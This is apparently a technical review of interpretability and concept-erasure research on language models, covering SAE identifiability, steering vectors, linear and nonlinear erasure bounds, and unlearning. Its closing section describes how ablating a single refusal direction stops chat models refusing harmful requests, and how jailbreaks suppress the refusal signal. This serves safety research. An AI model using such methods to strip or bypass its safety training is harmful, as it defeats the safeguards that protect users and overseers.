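The causal inner product stays the same when a linear map transforms the token vectors, because the covariance matrix changes with them. The angles are therefore the same in all equivalent models that meet the diversity condition. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes the causal inner product as a change of coordinates that multiplies token vectors by A and activations by the inverse transpose of A, after which the ordinary dot product applies. The model's predictions are the same for any invertible A, so the choice of A has to depend on the assumption about random tokens.

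Perpendicularity under this inner product still does not show that two concepts are separable, because the definition only requires separable concepts to be perpendicular. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the perpendicularity in this line of work appears "practically everywhere", including where it should not. That is plausible because most pairs of unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmfulness and refusal also fit the definition poorly, because changing a request from harmless to harmful should change the chance that a safety-trained model refuses.

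### When sparse autoencoders recover features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find directions without labels or cosines between hand-picked concepts. An SAE approximates each activation as Dz, usually plus a constant. The columns of the dictionary D are feature directions, and the code z, which has only a few nonzero entries, gives the strength of each feature. A common type, the TopK SAE, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero.

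Features can be identifiable if we also assume sparsity, meaning that only a few are active at once. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a classical theorem about dictionaries in which no two codes with at most k active features produce the same activation. If two such dictionaries exactly reconstruct a suitable set of examples, they contain the same features, up to order and scale. The theorem uses a set of k·C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of features and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 features with 3 active, this is about 940,000. For 4,096 features with 40 active, it is more than 10¹⁹⁰, so the theorem can't guarantee identifiability for an SAE of realistic size. Far fewer examples can suffice in practice. In a test with 16 features, a TopK SAE trained on 50,000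 examples reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover the wrong feature strengths when several features are active at once. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model stores them in two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. The activation is then (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE that Cui and colleagues derive as optimal for this kind of arrangement returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

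The optimal sparse autoencoder (SAE) is provably unique and recovers all the features correctly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains at most one feature. The proof also requires that no two features' directions have a positive dot product. Realistic requests are far from the sparse limit because they involve a topic, a language, a tone and an intent at the same time.

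*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces extreme sparsity with a condition on the dictionary. It first proves that knowing the dictionary may not be enough to determine the codes. For example, if the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (1, 1) is either the sum of the first two or 1.41 times the third. Both codes are sparse and reconstruct the activation, but they imply that different concepts are present.

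A well-conditioned dictionary rules this out. For some small δ, it satisfies

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z built from the features active in any two observed examples. In other words, features that occur together, or in two examples under comparison, must be nearly perpendicular. If the features also occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, two SAEs with low reconstruction error must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The differences shrink to zero as the error does.

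Nelson and colleagues tested several designs on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained each design repeatedly with different random seeds. The overlap in the table is the number of features active in both runs' codes divided by the number active in either.

| SAE design | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M |
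|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Also allows negative strengths | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Adds a penalty for poor conditioning | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Adds a multistep encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

The full design was almost perfectly consistent on synthetic data, where its reconstruction error was 0.001. On Pythia, its error was 0.148 and it was less consistent than the standard TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimisation. The TopK SAE's overlap of 0.398 means that, of the 40 features active for a given activation, two runs typically had about 23 in common, even though their dictionaries looked very similar.

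Other studies disagree about which SAEs are consistent. Song and colleagues cite an overlap as low as 30% between the features of two standard SAEs. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between the dictionaries of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, but they selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, list TopK as inconsistent and present an algorithm that adjusts each feature's activation threshold during training. They prove that a version of it recovers all the true features under specific conditions, including that activations are sparse mixtures of those features. In tests on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a practical variant learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with.

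Individual features can differ greatly from the average. In the Pythia experiment by Song and colleagues, features that activated fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.514 between runs, compared with 0.964 for the group that activated most often. Hazardous technical knowledge is rare in ordinary text, so its features are probably among those less consistent between runs.

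An SAE's consistency between runs can also differ from its accuracy. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, an SAE with twice as many features as the data had a similarity of 0.95 to the true dictionary but only 0.77 between runs, because several learned features could match the same true one. In the example from Cui and colleagues, by contrast, two runs could agree perfectly and both miss the third feature.

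### Are steering vectors unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a successful steering vector does not reveal which direction represents a concept. For a small steering strength α, the effect on the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If v₀ is in the null space of J, then Jv₀ = 0 and

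J(v + v₀) = Jv

Steering with v therefore has the same effect as steering with v + v₀, even though the two vectors point in different directions. Because J depends on the activation, this holds for every prompt only if v₀ is in the null space of J for every prompt.

A null space exists only if J has rank below d. At the final layer, the diversity condition rules this out, since any change to f(x) then changes the relative probability of some token. In the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, some directions could have little or no effect on later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts, not the null space of J, and found an effective rank of at most 63 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. Activations therefore rarely vary in some directions, but a push along those directions may still affect later layers.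 If each prompt supplied one activation, the number of prompts alone limited the rank to 199.

They tested the idea on these two models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and used classifiers to compare the steered outputs. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

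A second test compared v with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but no Cohen's d was larger than about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and Cohen's d was 0.19.

These results mean little unless v itself had a substantial effect, because two vectors that both fail to change sentiment will also produce similar scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that steering reliably shifted behaviour, and they plot trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3. But they report no effect size for v compared with no steering, and a difference of 0.12 can't be interpreted without one.

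The first test also added unit vectors to v without first rescaling v. If v had length 5, the sum would have a cosine of 0.98 with v, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

A further test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the output scores directly. Adding one of these vectors to v had a substantial effect, moving the scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. However, a ratio of about 0.71 would arise even if every direction mattered equally, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, and replacing v with it is therefore a change about √2 times as large as adding a perpendicular vector. All five Qwen ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is some evidence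 that its perpendicular directions mattered less.

When they varied the prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores, but higher variance makes d smaller for a given difference in means.

The mathematical argument does not depend on these tests, and it implies that two vectors can have the same effect in steering but different effects when ablated to remove a concept. Suppose a model's activation is (h₁, h₂) and its output equals h₁. Steering by α along either (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises the output by α. Ablating (1, 0) sets the output to zero, as intended, but ablating (1, 1) leaves it at (h₁ − h₂)/2. If h₁ controls refusal and h₂ tracks the topic, ablating (1, 1) makes refusal depend on h₂, which previously had no effect on it.

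## The mathematical cost of erasing a concept

Making a concept unpredictable from a model's activations can damage a related concept if the two are correlated in the data. This can happen even if the developer knows exactly how the model represents the concept and that representation is perpendicular to everything else. Several theorems give the minimum damage.

Let X be the model's representation of a request, C the concept to erase and X′ the edited representation. In the example used below, C is harm, which is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. T is topic, which is +1 for chemistry and −1 for anything else. Harm and topic agree 80% of the time:

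| | Chemistry (t = +1) | Other topics (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (c = +1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Harmless (c = −1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The model stores c and t in separate coordinates, X = (c, t). Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The developer could set the first coordinate to zero. That leaves (0, t), which keeps the topic intact, but anyone who guesses "harmful" for every chemistry request will still be right 80% of the time. Concept erasure is stricter because it requires that X′ not help predict C at all, even through the topic.

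### When no linear predictor works

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear predictor of C has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

If every class has the same mean, no linear predictor b + w·X can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over a class C is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class, b + w·E[X | C]. When the class means are equal, this average prediction is the same for every class, so always guessing it does at least as well. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal for cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to w must be zero there, which forces the class means to be equal.

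Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between X and C. For an edit of the form X′ = PX + b,

Cov(X′, C) = P·Cov(X, C)

so the edit achieves linear erasure exactly when P sends Cov(X, C) to zero. With two classes, Cov(X, C) is parallel to the difference in means v. The harmful requests in the example have mean (1, 0.6) and the harmless ones (−1, −0.6), so v = (2, 1.2). As in the earlier chemistry example, v picks up part of the correlated topic.

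### The smallest linear edit

Many matrices send v to zero, including the one that sends everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

X′ = X − W⁺ΠW(X − E[X])

Here W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have variance 1 in every direction. The matrix Π projects onto the whitened Cov(X, C), and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product.

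With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

X′ = X − (w·(X − E[X]))v, where w = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This is the probe-based form of ablation, h − (h·w)a, with a = v. It avoids a problem with ordinary ablation, which can have different effects in two models with identical predictions. If one model's activations are an invertible matrix times the other's, the edited activations are related by the same matrix.

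Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that ordinary directional ablation is the same edit as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. Real activations are far from this because they vary much more along some directions than others.

In the example, LEACE subtracts c·(1, 0.6) from (c, t) and leaves (0, t − 0.6c). The second coordinate takes four values:

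| Request | Probability | t − 0.6c |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Harmless, chemistry | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Harmful, other | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Harmless, other | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The mean is 0 for both harmful requests (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6) and harmless ones, so linear erasure has succeeded. The sign of the value still gives the topic exactly. However, each value occurs in only one kind of request, so a nonlinear predictor can identify harmful requests exactly by answering "harmful" for 0.4 and −1.6.

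Even after the edit, guessing "harmful" whenever the value is positive is right 80% of the time, the same as before. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and the number of wrong guesses is not convex. The wrong guesses are rarer than the right ones, but their values are four times as far from zero, which makes the class means equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking examples when the class means are equal.

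Later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they could rebuild the concept from the information LEACE leaves. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. They argue that this may be enough in practice because networks seem to encode many features linearly.

### Preserving a chosen task

LEACE makes the smallest possible change, but it takes no account of which information the developer needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint for a task T:

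P·Cov(X, C) = 0 and P·Cov(X, T) = Cov(X, T)

Their method, now known as SPLINCE, is the smallest edit that satisfies both:

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

The columns of U span the whitened directions that have no covariance with C. The columns of V span the whitened Cov(X, T) and the directions that have no covariance with either C or T. A solution exists if the spans of the whitened concept and task directions share no nonzero vector. For one binary concept and one binary task, this requires only that Cov(X, C) and Cov(X, T) not be parallel.

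The table compares the three edits on the example. The fourth column gives the average topic coordinate for chemistry requests, which is 1 before any edit.

| Edit | Harm coordinate | Topic coordinate | Average for chemistry | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating v | −0.44(t − 0.6c) | 0.74(t − 0.6c) | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| LEACE | 0 | t − 0.6c | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| SPLINCE | 0.94(t − 0.6c) | 1.56(t − 0.6c) | 1 | 2.13 |

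All three keep the same quantity, t − 0.6c, and differ only in where they put it and how they scale it. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear model refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one.

The choice matters if the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model. A fixed layer that reads the topic from the second coordinate receives less than half the usual average signal after ablation, but the full average after SPLINCE. However, SPLINCE changes the activations more, and it puts topic information in the harm coordinate, where a fixed layer would process it as harm. The scaling factor also grows with the correlation between harm and topic. If the two agreed 95% of the time, the factor would rise from 1.56 to 5.3, and at 100% there would be no solution.

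In experiments on short biographies, SPLINCE removed gender with less damage to predictions of a person's profession than the other linear methods caused.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures interference between two concepts as the share of one concept's recoverability that is lost when LEACE removes the other. In the example, a linear predictor explains 100% of the variance in topic before the edit and 64% after it, so the interference is 0.36, the square of the correlation. Pont and Garth also trained a transformation that reduces interference between an unwanted concept and the task. Applying it before existing erasure methods raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage. This suggests that those methods did more damage than their level of erasure required.

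### Perfect erasure

Perfect erasure means that X′ and C are statistically independent, so no predictor of any kind can work. Information theory gives a limit on what can remain. The entropy H(X) is the number of bits needed, on average, to specify X, and the mutual information I(X′; X) is the number of bits that X′ provides about X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the bound

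I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | C)

The proof is short. The edit has access only to X, so once X is known, C provides no further information about X′. Therefore

I(X′; X) = I(X′; X, C) = I(X′; C) + I(X′; X | C)

The first term on the right is zero under perfect erasure, and the second cannot exceed H(X | C).

In the example, H(X) is 1.72 bits. Once harm is known, the only uncertainty left is the topic, which is split 80/20, so H(X | C) is 0.72 bits. Perfect erasure must therefore lose at least one bit.

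If some leakage is acceptable, let ε(u) be the smallest possible leakage I(X′; C) for an edit that keeps at least u bits about X. Then

max(0, u − H(X | C)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u·I(C; X) / H(X)

An edit can reach the upper limit by leaving X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and otherwise replacing it with a blank. For u = 1.2 bits, the smallest leakage is between 0.48 and 0.70 bits. Keeping all 1.72 bits means leaking the whole bit about harm. LEACE is at this extreme because its four output values completely identify the request.

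One code in the example, X′ = c·t, keeps as many bits as perfect erasure allows. It records only whether harm and topic agree. They agree for 80% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones, so the code is independent of harm, and its entropy is 0.72 bits. But the code also carries no information about the topic, because half of the requests where they agree are about chemistry, and so are half of those where they disagree.

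The general method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* produces the same code. It applies when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other. Here, each group has one kind of request with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The method merges equally likely kinds across the two groups, so harmful chemistry requests become indistinguishable from harmless requests about other topics. If the probabilities don't match, a partly random assignment can still erase the concept perfectly, but it keeps fewer bits than the limit allows.

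Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reach a more optimistic-sounding result. They assume that X = f(U, C), where U contains everything except the concept and is independent of it. An encoder produces X′, and a decoder reconstructs X from X′ and C. If X′ is independent of C and the reconstruction is perfect, then

I(X′; X) = H(X | C) = H(U)

so erasure loses nothing except the concept. What this guarantees depends on what U is. In the example, the only variable that fits the assumptions is agreement, because topic is not independent of harm. This is a two-valued version of Darmois's height-and-weight construction.

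The same decoder can also change the concept when given a different value of C. Suppose a developer uses it to turn a harmful chemistry request into a harmless one. Agreement stays fixed, so in this example changing whether a request is harmful always changes its topic too, and the decoder returns a harmless request about something else.

Simai and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised and acknowledge that it is impossible to erase C completely and preserve U perfectly when the two are entangled. In a simulation, weak dependence between U and C caused correspondingly small losses.

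If harm and topic were independent, erasing harm would not require losing any information about topic. LEACE would leave (0, t). The limit would then be one bit, and X′ = t would reach it. The agreement code would also reach it, so the number of bits retained would not show whether an edit had kept the topic. He and colleagues use the same case to show that an edited representation can be independent of a concept and still reveal it to anyone who also knows the topic.

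How much information real representations lose has to be measured. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually remove nonlinear dependence on a concept and track how useful the representation remains at each stage in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Erasure preserved more useful information in more capable models, whose representations they describe as better disentangled. This is some evidence that the loss may shrink as models improve, although the concepts they consider are social and demographic attributes.

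### The minimum error on a correlated task

Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, as the agreement code shows. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a bound in terms of errors. Suppose two groups differ in how often a yes-or-no label is "yes", with base rates p₀ and p₁. If a predictor's answers are independent of the group, its error rates in the two groups satisfy

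error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Independence means that the predictor answers "yes" at the same rate q in both groups. In a group where the true rate is p, the predictor's error rate must be at least |p − q|. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least |p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q|, which is at least |p₀ − p₁| for any q.

In the example, 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones are about chemistry. After perfect erasure of harm, a topic predictor's error rates in the two groups must therefore add up to at least 0.6. Because the groups are equally large, any topic predictor is wrong at least 30% of the time, whereas before the edit a predictor could always be right. A predictor can reach this 30% minimum, for example, by classifying every harmless request correctly and labeling only a quarter of the harmful chemistry requests "chemistry", so that it predicts "chemistry" for 20% of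 the requests in each group.

The overall error rate would be much lower if harmful requests were rare. If 1% of requests were harmful and the base rates stayed the same, the same predictor would have an overall error rate of only 0.6%, with every error on a harmful request. A developer might not mind if a model lost information about the topic only when a request was harmful. However, the bound does not guarantee that an actual erasure method will confine its errors to harmful requests.

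*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers the stricter requirement that features have the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each outcome class. In the example, the features would have to reveal nothing about harm, either across all requests or among requests on the same topic. If the base rates differ between the groups, such features contain no information about the topic.

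They also derive the trade-off for partial erasure:

signal ≤ (overall leakage + leakage within a topic) / |p₀ − p₁|

The signal of a yes-or-no guess about the topic is the share of chemistry requests it labels "chemistry" minus the share of other requests it labels "chemistry". Overall leakage is the difference between the shares of harmful and harmless requests it labels "chemistry". A perfect guess has a signal of 1, an overall leakage of 0.6 and no leakage within a topic, so it is exactly on the line. Replacing the guess with a fixed answer for a random half of requests halves both the signal and the leakage. On three datasets about income and reoffending, existing methods for learning fair features stayed within the bound, but most fell well below it.

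### Erasing only what the topic does not imply

Linear erasure involves a similar conflict. He and colleagues prove that if a task and a concept are associated, no edit can do all three of the following:

- make the concept linearly unpredictable overall
- make it linearly unpredictable among examples with the same task label
- keep a linear signal for the task

In the example, LEACE leaves harmful and harmless chemistry requests distinguishable. Its output is 0.4 for the harmful ones and 1.6 for the harmless ones, so a threshold at 1 separates them perfectly. SPLINCE has the same problem because it only rescales that output.

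Their alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE, removes the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests within each topic. In the example, it leaves (0.6t, t). The topic is intact, and harm can be predicted only from the topic, with 80% accuracy. Funke and colleagues pursue a similar goal during training with their conditional method.

The choice between these goals matters in practice. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays in which a collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, if information about the tube were perfectly erased, the diagnostic error rates for these two groups would add up to at least 0.77. Task-Conditional LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE lost, and leaked a similar amount of information about the tube within each diagnosis. On 85 pairs of facial attributes,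 LEACE left this kind of leakage in all four image models tested.

A developer who wants to keep a model's chemistry capabilities presumably accepts that chemistry requests are more often harmful than others. The conditional goal seems to suit this developer better, and it avoids the part of the damage that comes from hiding what the topic itself implies.

### Overlapping regions in image generators

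A 2026 theorem gives a lower bound on damage when concepts overlap in activation space. It concerns diffusion models, which generate images from text by removing noise step by step. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, represent a concept such as "horse" as the region of activations that produce pictures of horses. If a developer erases the concept, then

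γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

- κ is the share of the target's region that overlaps with other concepts' regions.
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- γ is the average distance by which activations move for prompts about other concepts.
- L limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement.

After erasure, a prompt that used to produce a horse almost every time must do so with probability at most ε, so its activation must move by at least about (1 − ε)/L. If the horse region overlaps the donkey region, the donkey activations in the overlap move too. Perfect erasure without damage is therefore impossible whenever κ > 0.

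The last step relies on strong assumptions. The edit must move every activation in the region, whichever prompt produced it, so the theorem doesn't cover edits that use information from elsewhere in the network to tell donkey prompts from horse prompts. Wang and colleagues also need a regularity assumption to connect κ and γ, because κ is a share of the horse region, whereas γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts, most of which may be far from that region.

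They tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with five targets. The table gives results for six of the methods. "Erased" is the share of direct prompts that no longer produced the target, and "neighbours kept" is the success rate on related concepts relative to the original model's.

| Method | Erased | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% |
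| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% |

None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90% on the first measure and above 80% on the second. However, STEREO and CPE erased the targets almost equally well, and STEREO scored 54 points lower on neighbours, so most of its damage to them was avoidable.

STEREO did more damage when the estimated overlap, κ, was higher. It kept 32% of neighbours when erasing "castle" (κ about 0.27) and 2% when erasing "dog" (κ about 0.89). The trend was much weaker in a second set of five targets. As κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average share of neighbours kept across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. All the targets were objects, and Wang and colleagues did not test harmful content.

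### Damage from editing weights

Some methods erase concepts from image generators by using least squares to edit a weight matrix. UCE, for example, changes the matrix so that the target concept's vector produces a neutral output while the vectors on a list of preserved concepts produce their usual outputs. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the output for a preserved concept can change at least λ times as much as the output for the target, where λ measures the overlap between the two concepts' vectors after a normalisation similar to whitening.

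Because of the normalisation, a high cosine alone does not cause damage. With one target and one preserved concept, least squares can fit both exactly unless their vectors are parallel. Conflict arises when the list of preserved concepts is so long that the vectors are no longer linearly independent. Zhang and colleagues instead allow only updates that leave the output for every listed concept unchanged. This requires the target's vector to have a component outside the span of the listed vectors, and the smaller that component is, the larger the update must be. Outputs for concepts not on the list may still change.

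Most unlearning methods for language models change the weights gradually, using two sets of examples. They try to raise the model's loss on the forget set without raising it on the retain set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be*, work out when a single small step cannot do both. Let θ be the angle between the gradients of the two losses. Let q be the required increase in the forget loss, as a fraction of the largest increase that a step of that length could produce. Damage to the retain set is unavoidable exactly when

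cos θ > √(1 − q²)

A step perpendicular to the retain gradient has no first-order effect on the retain loss, and it can achieve a fraction sin θ of the largest possible increase in the forget loss, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine of this angle is 0.6, the fraction is 80%. Slower unlearning leaves more room to avoid damage. A developer who needs 90% of the maximum increase cannot avoid damage if the cosine is above 0.44, but one who needs only half can avoid it up to 0.87.

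This condition is exact only to first order and for one step. The angle changes as the weights change, and Chen and colleagues expect the conflict to become harder to avoid after several steps on the same forget data. The retain loss is an average, so it can stay constant while the model gets worse at a closely related subject and better at something else.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

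The information bound assumes that X takes finitely many values. Activations are effectively continuous, and specifying a continuous variable exactly takes infinitely many bits, so the limit H(X | C) no longer restricts anything. In practice, researchers have to measure what particular predictors can recover.

LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it. As He and colleagues show, the squared error on new data is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. A few hundred prompts are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions. The guarantee also depends on how often harm and topic occur together. If harm and topic were uncorrelated in users' requests, the LEACE output from the example, t − 0.6c, would average −0.6 for harmful requests and 0.6 for harmless ones, so a linear predictor could detect harm again.

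The theorems about X′ also assume that later computation depends on X′ alone. In a transformer, attention can bring back information about harm from other tokens in the prompt, so erasing the concept from one token's activation doesn't erase it from the model.

Zhao and Gordon's bound holds for any network, including language models. But it applies only if the model's answers about the topic are independent of whether a request is harmful, which few developers want. Such a model would identify chemistry equally often in harmful and harmless requests, even though chemistry appears in them at different rates.

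The theorem for image generators is harder to transfer to language models. It needs a test for whether an output contains the concept, and a limit, L, on how quickly the probability that it does can change. In a language model, a small change in activations can switch an early token from "Sure" to "Sorry" and change the rest of the answer. L could therefore be very large, which would make the bound close to zero.

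In most of these results, the concept is a label on each request, but hazardous knowledge has no single value of C to erase. Chen and colleagues' condition covers such knowledge because it needs only examples to forget and examples to keep. However, it depends on gradients that developers have to measure in each model.

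## How far refusal, harm and topic directions overlap

In the chat models measured so far, the refusal and harmfulness directions are nearly perpendicular in some layers and closely aligned in others. Steering along one also has different effects from steering along the other, so the two concepts are at least partly separate. But most of these measurements compare harmful prompts with harmless prompts on other subjects, so part of each direction may represent the prompts' topic.

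*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

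This showed that a single direction was enough to control refusal, but not that it was the only one. It also left open whether the direction represented refusal or harm. Arditi and colleagues computed it by comparing harmful with harmless prompts, and chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The two groups therefore differ in both harm and refusal, and the difference between their mean activations includes both. Either could explain the yoga answer. The model may have represented yoga as dangerous, or steering may have triggered a refusal and the model then generated a typical reason for it.

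### Prompts where harm and refusal come apart

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds for versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.

They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The model has seen the full instruction at both points. They compared these two tokens because a model may stop refusing a prompt when the formatting tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

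At each token, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters, one of harmful prompts that the model refused and one of harmless prompts that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the harmful prompts it accepted and the harmless prompts it refused tended to be closer to.

| Unusual prompt | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
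| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations grouped by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the whole prompt. The harmfulness direction is the difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

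Steering a harmless request along either direction made the models refuse it, so refusal rates alone could not show that the directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, which turns the request into a question about harm. For example, the prompt states that the user wants to make a cake and asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so a harmful request calls for a word typical of compliance and a harmless one for a word typical of refusal. The table shows their examples.

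| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have left the answer at "Certainly". The answer changed to "No", so the direction seems to promote words associated with refusing, even when they give the wrong answer.

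A reader of the group's online summary objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, because a model that refuses declines to answer. The reader argued that steering along the refusal direction therefore fails to produce a refusal when it produces "No", which casts doubt on the claim that the direction mediates refusal. One of the researchers replied that the prompt allowed only two answers, so the "refusal rate" in this test was the share of "No" answers. The name "refusal direction" mainly described the effect of steering along it, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal in the context. That effect may be shallower than deciding to decline. The researcher added that without the two fixed answers, a steered model might sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still say something like "No".

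The reply narrows the claim about refusal, but the main result still holds. Steering along the harmfulness direction, but not the refusal direction, changed the model's answer about harm as a change of judgement would.

Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. On Qwen2, it was 75% accurate on persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

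The group also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A single harmfulness direction is therefore partly an average over different kinds of harm. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) represents harmfulness as a subspace built from directions for narrower concepts, with one dominant direction. If refusal directions vary less, changing how a model refuses one kind of request is likely to affect how it refuses others. The group suggests this may be one reason why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area can make it unsafe in many.

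### The angle depends on the layer and the token

The angle between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer, so a single cosine cannot describe a whole model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart, nearly perpendicular, between layers 20 and 28. An attempt to change only refusal would therefore be more likely to change the harmfulness signal too at layer 12 than at layer 27.

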